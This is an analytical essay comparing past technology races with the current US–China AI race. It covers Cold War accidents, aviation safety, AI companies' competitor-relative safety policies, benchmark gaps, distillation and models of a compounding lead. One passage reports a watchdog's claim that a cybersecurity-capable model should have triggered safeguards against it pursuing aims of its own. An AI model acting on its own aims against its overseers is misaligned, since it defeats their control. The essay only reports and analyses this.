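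K-19 was the first Soviet nuclear submarine with ballistic missiles, and the navy built it in a hurry to match the American Polaris submarines. In July 1961, while it was in the North Atlantic, its reactor lost its coolant through a damaged pipe. The submarine had no backup cooling system, so crewmen built one beside the reactor, and eight of them soon died of radiation. The captain, Nikolai Zateyev, blamed rushed construction, but accounts differ about what had damaged the pipe.

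The Apollo 1 astronauts died in a fire during a rehearsal on the launch pad. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen, in which many materials burn fiercely, and the hatch opened inwards, so the crew could not get out. President Kennedy's end-of-decade deadline put NASA under pressure. But NASA had used pure oxygen in earlier spacecraft without a fire, and it did not class the test as dangerous because the rocket had no fuel in it. NASA then flew no astronauts for about 20 months while it redesigned the spacecraft, and still reached the Moon first.

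In the two years before the Soviet Union launched Soyuz 1, the United States flew ten crews and the Soviet Union flew none. All three earlier Soyuz launches, which carried no crew, had gone badly wrong. Participants recalled that political leaders pressed for a flight around May Day. Vladimir Komarov, the cosmonaut aboard Soyuz 1, died when its parachute failed to open properly. A popular story that Yuri Gagarin tried to pass on a memo listing 203 faults comes from a late source that many historians distrust.

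The leak at Sverdlovsk came from a military laboratory that made anthrax in violation of the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. Ken Alibek, a former manager in the Soviet programme, heard that workers had removed a clogged filter and not replaced it before the next shift. Some Soviet officials believed the United States was still secretly making biological weapons. If that belief drove the Soviet programme, the Soviet Union was racing to match weapons that the United States had given up in 1969.

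Boeing had considered designing a new airliner, but in 2011 its customer American Airlines decided to buy a version of the Airbus A320 with more efficient engines. Boeing quickly chose to put new engines on the old 737 instead. To compensate for a change in how the plane handled, it added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and didn't mention the software in the pilots' manual. A congressional inquiry blamed the crashes that followed on pressure to compete with Airbus, along with weak oversight by the US regulator. The airline involved in the first crash had also fitted a badly calibrated sensor to the plane.

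### Does a pattern survive?

In five of the seven cases the side that had the accident was behind, which fits the idea that the side behind takes more risks. However, three of those five accidents were Soviet. The Soviet Union was usually behind, but it also hid its accidents, which made it harder for engineers to learn from them. Newspapers reported that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and officials blamed the deaths at Sverdlovsk on bad meat. We therefore cannot separate the effect of being behind from the effect of secrecy in these cases.

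These seven cases are also not a fair sample. People remember them because they were terrible and involved a rival, and nobody has counted the rushed projects that went well. The leader had serious accidents too. The American submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people on board, many more than died on K-19. The US Navy responded with a strict inspection programme and has never lost a submarine certified under it, although the arms race went on for decades.

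Economising can make technology less safe even without a rival. The Chernobyl type of reactor was designed to produce electricity, and Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, says that its designers seem to have put efficiency ahead of safety.

These accidents mostly hurt the people who caused them, their neighbours or their customers, whereas the formal race models assume a shared disaster. A government that risks the lives of its own rocket crews may be far more careful with a technology that could destroy the country. The record shows that people under pressure accept local risks, but it includes only one well-known case of a possible risk to everyone.

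### The fear that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller pointed out that an atomic explosion would be hotter than anything before it on Earth. This heat might make nuclei in the air or the sea fuse, releasing more heat and spreading the reaction around the world. Ord recounts that Robert Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton recalled thinking it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run such a risk.

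The physicists calculated that the hot gas would radiate energy away faster than fusing nitrogen nuclei could produce it, so any reaction in the atmosphere would die out. A 1946 report set out the argument in detail, using assumptions that made ignition easier than it probably was. By then the United States had already exploded the first atomic bomb, in the Trinity test of July 1945.

Ord thinks the scientists deserve credit for investigating at all, but he is not sure they managed the risk well. Because of wartime secrecy, nobody outside the project reviewed the calculation. The people who did the calculation also wanted the bomb to work. He suggests that a second team could have done the analysis independently and another group could have been assigned to argue against going ahead.

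His best evidence that an outside check was needed is the Castle Bravo test of 1954. Scientists expected the hydrogen bomb to yield 5 megatons, but it yielded three times that. They had assumed one form of lithium in the fuel, lithium-7, would add nothing, but it contributed more energy than the form they were relying on. Fallout spread much further than planned and reached a Japanese fishing boat. One of its crew later died.

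A calculation that finds no danger is only as reliable as the people who made it. If one such calculation in 100 contains a serious mistake, and a mistaken one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hiding a real disaster, the overall risk is at least 1 in 100,000, however small the calculated risk. That may still be too high for a disaster that would affect the whole world.

The Bravo mistake does not show that the earlier ignition calculation was equally weak, because that calculation had a margin for error, while the 1954 yield figure was a best estimate. But the race clearly affected how scientists checked the ignition calculation. Fear of a German bomb justified the secrecy, which continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, when there was no longer a close rival.

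### How airlines became safer while competing

Aircraft makers and airlines compete hard and earn thin profits, yet flying has become extremely safe. The University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) puts a passenger's risk of dying on an American airliner at less than 1 in 98 million. Such figures depend on the years included, because deaths come in rare, large accidents, such as the January 2025 collision over Washington that killed all 64 people on an airliner.

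Will Hunt, a researcher at Berkeley, interviewed people in the aviation industry for a 2020 study of how it was adopting AI. He looked for signs of a race to the bottom in safety. Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, reports that Hunt found little evidence that competition would overwhelm safety, and some evidence of a slow race to the top.

One reason is that regulators require a new aircraft system to pass a long certification process before anyone can sell it, so a company gains little by skipping tests. Its competitors must meet the same requirement, so complying does not put a careful company at a disadvantage. Companies were using AI first for jobs such as route planning and predicting repairs, where a mistake was less likely to kill anyone.

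A crash is also very expensive for the company that caused it. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing faced large fines, lost orders and suffered lasting damage to its reputation. Passengers who lose confidence in one airline may avoid the others too, which gives rivals a reason to help each other. When an Airbus advertisement implied that its planes were safer than Boeing's, many airlines objected and Airbus withdrew it.

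Companies therefore share information about their mistakes. Anyone working in American aviation can report a problem anonymously and without punishment. Analysts combine the reports with other data and look for faults that could cause an accident. Finding a fault at one airline may then save passengers on another.

The 737 MAX shows how this system can fail. The American regulator had handed much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, and Boeing did not tell the regulator enough about the new software. Competition with Airbus created pressure to compromise on safety, as the race models predict, and the regulation meant to counter that pressure was weak. Hunt's study is also better evidence of companies' caution with automation than of why flying became safer over the previous fifty years.

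He found that military aviation was even slower than civilian aviation to adopt automation. This is evidence against the fear that armed forces will rush to hand control to machines, but his findings were preliminary and came before the drone warfare in Ukraine.

A country that is catching up can also use technology safely. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding told Schmidt Sciences that China has a remarkable safety record in civil aviation and nuclear power and often leads the world on safety measures in those industries. In both, China bought foreign designs and joined international inspection schemes, so it could import safety practices along with the machines.

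### Sharing nuclear locks with an enemy

In the early 1960s the United States began fitting some of its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone without the code from arming the weapon. According to Trager, it also shared the technology with the Soviet Union, though it seems to have passed on a general description rather than the devices themselves. The two governments were in an arms race, but each would have suffered if a rogue officer on the other side had started a war.

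A lock was unusually easy to share because it did not make Soviet weapons more powerful. Ding, who has studied why the United States shared nuclear safety technology in some cases but not others, argues that the technology matters as well as the politics. A rival can build a simple lock from a description, but more advanced locks are part of the warhead's design. Helping with those takes much more trust, because it requires long contact between engineers and could reveal secrets. The United States reportedly turned down a Chinese request for such help in the 1990s.

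Cooperation of this kind is now difficult. In 2016 China and the United States jointly opened a centre for nuclear security near Beijing. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, reports (2026) that rivalry has since derailed official contacts. Experts from the two countries met at the centre in July 2026 but could not speak for their governments.

### Technology roulette

Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, thinks armed forces are preparing for the wrong danger. In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), he accepts that the United States has strong reasons to seek better weapons than its rivals, but he argues that superiority is not the same as security because it cannot deter accidents, even if it may deter attacks.

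He expects a lead to make accidents more likely. Rivals usually copy a new technology soon after the leader introduces it, and they may spend less on safety. More countries then have complex systems that few people understand and that can interact in ways nobody planned. For example, an engineered virus that escapes from one country's laboratory can kill people in all of them.

Suppose five countries each have a 2% chance a year of an accident that harms everyone. The chance of at least one accident is 9.6% in a year and 64% in ten years. If the leader halves its own risk, the yearly chance falls only to 8.7%. If it also helps the other four halve theirs, the yearly chance falls to 4.9%.

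Danzig therefore wants the United States to work with its opponents on accident reporting, shared controls and joint emergency plans. He also wants the US armed forces to design systems that fail less badly and to plan for accidents as seriously as for attacks. He places little hope in keeping "humans in the loop" (having a person approve what a machine does).

Danzig concedes that nobody can estimate these risks reliably, so his argument indicates the direction of the effect but not its size. He also only presumes that rivals will be less careful, and China's record in aviation and nuclear power counts against this. But secret military programmes have no customers to lose and no independent regulator, so a good civilian record may not carry over to them.

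### What AI companies promise if their rivals are careless

Many AI companies publish policies on which safeguards a model must have before release. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found thirteen such policies in October 2025. At least six, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, measured risk partly by comparison with what competitors had released.

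OpenAI's April 2025 policy is the most explicit. It says OpenAI may "adjust" its own required safeguards if another company releases a model with dangerous abilities and without "comparable" safeguards. OpenAI promises to do this only if the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and says it will announce the change and stay more protective than the other company. Google DeepMind's September 2025 policy allows weaker security for a model whose abilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security.

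The reasoning is that a safeguard achieves little if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. Williams and colleagues object that a company can easily overestimate a rival's model or miss some of its safeguards. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, also grow with the number of users, so a second careless company makes them worse. Williams and colleagues note that no aircraft manufacturer could persuade a regulator to relax its standards because a competitor had killed more people.

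Small errors in judging a rival's risk could compound. Suppose each company tries to stay 10% safer than its rival but overestimates the rival's risk by 20%. Its own risk will then be 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 times the rival's. If the companies take turns adjusting, the risk will more than double after ten rounds, although each believes it is the safer one.

The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". A broader clause followed in 2024, and in February 2026 the company rewrote the whole policy. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

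Anthropic's policy gives competition as the reason. The company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong case that the model is safe, but only if it has a significant lead or all its close competitors can make such a case themselves. Otherwise, it says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

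GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* confirms that Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment to pause but did not lower any existing safeguard. The new policy also requires regular risk reports, which Anthropic aims to submit to outside reviewers. The change is good evidence that competition led Anthropic to weaken a promise, but it does not yet show that competition made a model more dangerous.

### Have companies cut their testing?

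The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, compared with several months for earlier ones. The report relied on unnamed testers, who blamed competition. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster. Both accounts may be true, since automation speeds up known tests but cannot replace months of people looking for unexpected problems. One tester said that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

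Anthropic (2026) documents a minor example. In 2024 the company admitted that it had finished a set of safety tests three days late. It then lengthened the required interval between tests from three months to six, saying that a tight timetable led to rushed and poorer work.

*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by the watchdog group The Midas Project, says that companies tend to set aside commitments that conflict with releasing a model. Its example is GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026 and classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. The group says this classification should have triggered safeguards against the model pursuing aims of its own. OpenAI disputed this, saying its policy required those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

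Anthropic recently slowed its AI development to improve safety, the opposite of what a race to the bottom predicts. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

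Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers' choices change the chance of an AI disaster, so it is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. Critics think the choices of his company, Anthropic, have been mixed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi describes an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, pointed to the company's weakened pause commitment and its remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei responded by listing costly steps Anthropic had taken, including delaying an earlier model and blocking many biological questions.

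The six-week delay was a real competitive setback. Amodei puts the gap between leading American companies at a few months, and the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead, but an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. It is too early to know whether competitors will use the time to catch up or to do more safety work themselves.

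## Can the countries and companies that trail in AI still catch up?

Chinese companies have stayed close behind American ones in AI without catching up. In late 2026 their best models were probably six to nine months behind, and China had about a ninth as much AI computing power as the United States. The gap could widen if AI speeds up AI research more for the leaders than for those behind them, but nobody has shown that it does.

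### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI combines scores from dozens of tests into one index. By this measure, American companies have made every leading AI model since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. In December 2025 the best American model scored about 154 and the best Chinese models about 145. At 14 points a year, that nine-point gap equals a little under eight months. American models had passed 145 in April, about eight months earlier.

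Other groups use different tests or compare different models. In the table, the figure by CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, comes from The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The British AI Security Institute's figure comes from NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, and Bloomberg Intelligence's comes from Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. The scores by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, come from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses Epoch's index to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones.

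| Measured by | Period | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023–2025 | Best Chinese and American models | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | Spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models | About 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | January–May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
| AI Security Institute | Mid-2026 | Chinese open-weight and leading closed models | 4–7 months |
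| Bloomberg Intelligence | Autumn 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and an Anthropic model | 3% |
| Artificial Analysis | Late November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 | 18 points (47 against 65) |

The 3% gap looks small because it comes from a test that both models do very well on. DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4, but the test can't show how they would compare on harder work. Stanford's AI Index also put the gap at 2.7% in April, according to Caixin Global (2026).

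DeepSeek's model did worse on CAISI's private tests than in the company's own report. A company can tune a model to public tests, so the use of private tests is a reason to trust CAISI's figure. But CAISI is a government agency and may have a political interest in the result. It also found that the gap was widening, while The Decoder points out that Artificial Analysis's index showed the gap holding steady.

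Measuring the lag in months can also obscure a growing gap in ability. Edwards and Emberson found that open-weight models were four months, or eight points, behind, up from three months in an earlier study. At 14 points a year, gaining eight points would take about seven months. If both the four-month and eight-point estimates are right, the best closed models were improving at closer to 24 points a year in early 2026.

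For a few weeks in the summer, China seemed to have almost caught up. In June a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, appeared to match Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as an agent, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). In July, Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, came third on Artificial Analysis's index, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). By late November its successor was 18 points behind the leader, with models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in between. Not all of the drop reflects better American models, because Artificial Analysis had added tests on which Chinese models did worse, such as one for how often a model makes things up.

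First place among American companies changes within weeks. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reached the top of Artificial Analysis's index on 28 October, when only selected users could use it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and by the end of the month it was the highest-scoring public model. The blogger Alberto had written in September, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, that he expected other companies to struggle to catch Anthropic and OpenAI. Google's brief lead suggests that a company with enough chips, money and researchers can still catch up.

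### What do laggards learn from the leaders?

AI companies read each other's papers and can build on open-weight models. These spillovers run both ways between the United States and China. The American company Cursor built its coding model on a Chinese open-weight one, which made Cursor's model much cheaper to run.

A company that is behind can also learn from a closed model through distillation. It sends the stronger model a huge number of questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This saves much of the trial and error needed to get good answers. But a company that relied on distillation alone would always be behind, like the Soviet engineers who copied IBM's computers.

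In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to TokenFeed. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so no single account had to look very unusual. Several leading Chinese companies deny that distillation explains their progress.

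It is unclear how much distillation matters. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate the capability China gets from its own chips, researchers and data from what it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, spying, returning researchers, distillation and the use of American models in research. They think distillation deserves the most attention because it is plausibly important and easier to stop than the other channels. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that the simplest explanation for that model's strength is that its developer, Z.ai, is very skilled. Z.ai's researchers have worked on this line of models since 2021. Both views may be right, since it takes skill to turn another model's answers into a good model.

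American companies have made distillation harder. They hide the reasoning that a model produces before it answers, which is useful for training other models, and Anthropic described stronger defences in October. DeepSeek is reportedly having trouble as a result. Tom's Hardware suggests these defences could help increase the lag from between three and six months to nine months.

Much tacit knowledge moves only when people do, and more of it has moved to the United States so far. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 still did. Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones, and a shortage of chips leaves their researchers less free to try out ideas.

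### Chips and money

Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate that China "meaningfully lags only on compute", meaning the chips that train and run AI. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), the United States had 77% of the world's AI computing power in May 2025 and China had 12%, a ratio of about six to one. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the ratio at about nine to one. The two estimates may count chips differently, so the difference between them is weak evidence of a trend.

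American controls on chip exports, a narrower version of CoCom's Cold War controls, are one reason China is short of advanced chips. Chinese chipmakers also can't buy EUV lithography machines, so they struggle to make good substitutes. Huawei's next AI chip, the Ascend 950DT, will do 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin does 50 quadrillion. The gap in memory is smaller, at 144 gigabytes against 288. China could make up for weak chips by using more of them, which takes more electricity, and it generates about twice as much as the United States. But Qian points out that extra electricity can't replace the advanced chips and memory that China is short of.

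Chinese companies had partly got round the controls by renting chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. The US Commerce Department recently tightened its rules on such rentals, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed new models as a result. The region now has spare computing capacity that Chinese companies cannot use.

Limited capital also holds back Chinese labs, especially start-ups, according to Brookings, though Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence thinks a price war could keep the Chinese industry unprofitable until 2030. He also thinks the export controls may be growing less effective, because Chinese engineers are getting better at fitting models to the chips they have.

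The chip shortage has not yet put Chinese models years behind, partly because distillation and open research save computing power. The shortage has a bigger effect on how much AI China can use, because a country with an equally good model but a ninth of its rival's computing power can run only about a ninth as many copies.

### When would a lead in AI compound?

Sytsma's model of decisive economic advantage, which he built for RAND, follows the gaps between a leader and a follower. One gap is in the quality of their AI, one is in how widely their economies use it, and one is in their hardware. In the simplest version, chips are plentiful and investment responds quickly, so only the gap in quality, x, and the gap in use, z, matter. Once any initial head start has ended, they change according to

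dx/dt = kz − ax

dz/dt = lx − bz

These have the same form as Richardson's equations for an arms race. Here k measures how much wider use improves the technology, for instance by producing data to learn from, and l how much better technology encourages wider use. The numbers a and b are the rates at which the gaps would close by themselves as knowledge leaks and the follower adopts AI. Both gaps shrink to nothing if

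a + b > 0 and ab > kl

Suppose a and b are both 0.2 and the two gaps start equal. If k and l are both 0.1, the gaps shrink by 10% a year and halve in seven years. If k and l are both 0.3, the gaps grow by 10% a year and double in seven years. The gaps are logarithmic, so doubling one turns a twofold advantage into a fourfold one.

A lead can therefore compound even while knowledge leaks, as long as the feedback between quality and use is stronger than the leaks. It is certain to compound if a is negative, meaning that better AI helps its owner improve AI so much that the quality gap grows on its own. Sytsma calls this case an intelligence explosion.

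Scarce chips can stop a lead from compounding. In one of his examples, a and b are 0.15, k is 0.2 and l is 0.4. Since kl (0.08) is larger than ab (about 0.02), the gaps would grow if chips were plentiful. But the leader can't get enough chips to use its AI as widely as it wants, so its lead lasts through the 20 years of the simulation but stays limited. The shortage stops protecting the follower if the leader can spend its extra income on chips fast enough, because the poorer follower can't afford to match the leader's hardware.

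### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, giving the leader a head start of three to 24 months. The gap closed in about 20% of runs. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39 to 62% of runs, depending on the head start and on how fast investment responded. In the rest, the gap was still growing but mostly small, with the leader's income on average about 30% higher than the follower's.

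Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 included an intelligence explosion. Another 80 reached it because the leader reinvested its income in hardware, and only two through the feedback between quality and use alone. Sytsma reports a median time of about ten years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one.

These percentages depend heavily on the ranges he chose. He drew a from −0.5 to 0.3, so about five runs in eight assumed an intelligence explosion from the start. Roughly 78% of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. He also let k and l take any value from 0 to 1. If chips were plentiful, a random pair of these values would make the gaps grow about 65% of the time, even with the fastest leaks he allowed. The simulations can therefore show which feedbacks matter most, but not how likely a runaway lead is.

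The most extreme value of a is also hard to defend. Sytsma started from estimates that AI doing AI research would speed up software progress about fourfold, then assumed that half of this progress counts towards quality and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed survives leaks. This gives a difference in growth rates of about 0.5 a year, which would widen the logarithmic gap by the same amount every year. But the model uses it as the rate at which the gap compounds, which is a much stronger assumption.

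He then tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times the follower's. "Full-stack denial" slows the leader's research and hardware expansion. "Ecosystem containment" limits how widely other countries use the leader's AI. The table shows how often each strategy kept the gap from reaching a hundredfold within 20 years.

| Follower's response | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
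|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Acting earlier helped most against an intelligence explosion, where early, strong denial worked about a quarter of the time. Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than strength. This conclusion fits leads without an explosion less well. In those cases, strong denial worked three times as often as weak denial when both began at the same point, and starting somewhat later made little difference.

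In the model, the follower uses denial against the leader. With American chip controls, the leader uses it against the follower, so these results are not evidence about whether the controls work. China has few comparable ways to slow American research.

In the model, AI can replace human workers completely, works reliably and stays under control, and there are only two blocs. The rates also stay fixed however wide the gap becomes. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up got easier as the gap grew, some gaps that grow without limit in the model would instead become very large but stay finite. That seems likely for countries that can buy or copy the leader's products.

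### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Sytsma cites a related 2025 argument by the researcher Tom Davidson that one country could come to dominate the others simply by growing faster, without conquering them or stopping them from developing.

A lead of fixed length becomes more valuable when growth keeps speeding up. Suppose AI lets an economy double in four years, then in two, then in one, then in six months, and a second economy follows the same path one year later.

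| Year | Leader's output | Laggard's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 7.5 | 16.0 | 5.3 | 3.0 |

The trailing country makes no mistakes and is never more than a year behind, but its share of the two countries' combined output falls from almost half to a quarter. If both countries grew at the same steady rate, its share would not change.

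Growth can't speed up like this for long, because factories, mines and power stations take time to build. Once the leader reached these limits, the laggard would start to close the gap, and might also grow faster by trading with the leader. The argument is strongest if rapid growth lasts long enough for the leader to turn its wealth into a lasting military or political advantage.

### Does AI research by AI make this race different?

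In most of the earlier races, a shortage of skilled people, good factories or money held back the side behind. The machines did little or nothing to help design their successors. Many people in AI now think this is changing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

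Evidence published in November 2026 supports the claim that progress has sped up. OpenAI released figures on its models' loss, a measure of how badly they predict unseen text, using the company's own code as the text. The evaluation group METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The decline should have slowed, based on the usual relationship between loss and computing power.

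In the same month, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to earlier dates. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the authors expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research.

When leaders speed up, their lead compounds only if the laggards speed up by less. Chinese developers have said that their models are accelerating their research, and they can also use American models for it. If a laggard can rent the leader's best AI model to do research for a few dollars an hour, the leader loses its advantage about as fast as it gains it.

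Computing power is the best reason to expect this race to differ from earlier ones. A country that is short of human researchers can train more or hire them from abroad, but AI systems that do research need chips to run on, so a lead in chips becomes a lead in researchers. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast. The advantage in research speed is large but much smaller than the advantage in computing power, and the figures imply that speed rises with roughly the square root of computing power.

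Before the recent acceleration, CNAS (2025) similarly expected the country with the most computing power to benefit from a self-reinforcing cycle. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that Chinese chipmakers will still be behind during an intelligence explosion in 2027 and 2028. A country that can't make enough good chips until the 2030s could miss the period when they matter most.

Companies can also stop rivals from distilling their best models by keeping those models to themselves. Public rankings would then understate their lead. Spying would still be possible, and Parrack thinks American labs are not on course to protect their models from a determined government.

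It is not yet clear whether those behind in AI can still catch up. China's lag has grown and shrunk since 2023. The wider gap in late November could reflect a compounding lead, but it could also reflect tighter chip rules, less distillation or a change in the tests. A lag that kept growing through 2027 across several tests would be much stronger evidence that the lead is compounding.

### How large a lead would let the leader slow down?

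Amodei thinks American companies can't slow down by more than their lead over China without Chinese projects pulling ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar point in Situational Awareness in 2024, arguing that every month of lead would matter for safety.

Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and halves its speed while the laggard carries on as before. The laggard catches up after 14 months, and by then the leader has put off seven months of progress. But if half of the laggard's progress comes from copying the leader, the laggard slows to three-quarters speed. It then needs 28 months to catch up, and the leader can put off 14 months of progress. If the leader also stopped all copying, the laggard would move at half speed too and would not gain on the leader.

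This is why tilmanr and Schaeffer prefer to ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down, rather than how large it is now. *America First* likewise suggests that slowing American companies would probably slow progress on open models elsewhere, though it calls this speculation.

Amodei hopes that slowing down could provide an extra year or two. By the same arithmetic, a seven-month lead provides one year if about 42% of Chinese progress comes from copying, and two years only if about 71% does. Nobody has measured this share. According to TokenFeed, Anthropic wants tighter export controls and action against distillation, and hopes these would produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competition.

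Parrack thinks the United States could slow down and still stay ahead because its lead in chips matters more than its lead of a few months in research. If China used half its computing power for research, the United States could match that and still have about 17 times as much computing power left for other uses as China would. A steadier pace might cause little delay, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* also relies on the lead in chips, which it puts at ten to one.

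The lead in chips is a sounder basis for caution than a lead in models, because rivals can't copy a data centre the way they can copy a model. But Parrack's argument depends on export controls holding and rivals not stealing the models. China might also pool its chips in one project while American companies stayed divided. If four American companies split their country's ninefold advantage equally, each would still have more than twice China's total, so China could not overtake them by pooling alone.

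Qian doubts that a larger lead would make Americans willing to slow down. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead was far enough, nobody had a clear answer, and the policies they favoured implied that a larger lead was always better. She thinks fear of China's supposed advantages in talent, electricity and data affects the debate more than measured gaps do. If she is right, Americans will not slow down after widening their lead unless someone first says how large a lead is enough.

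President Trump has rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). Two weeks later, he signed the White House Accord, which set no limit on speed. China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and keep an American monopoly.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, sees China's reaction as one of the problems with seeking a large lead in AI. He asks how a somewhat better model would lead to military domination, and how China would respond if the United States seemed about to achieve it. A government that expected to lose everything might well speed up, steal more or threaten force. The United States would then have a larger lead but less freedom to use it to proceed cautiously.

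An agreement with China would make the size of the American lead in AI less important, but without ways to check that each side follows it, the United States would have to rely on its lead alone. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the two governments use their talks on AI to write joint guidelines for managing rapid progress and to prepare such checks.
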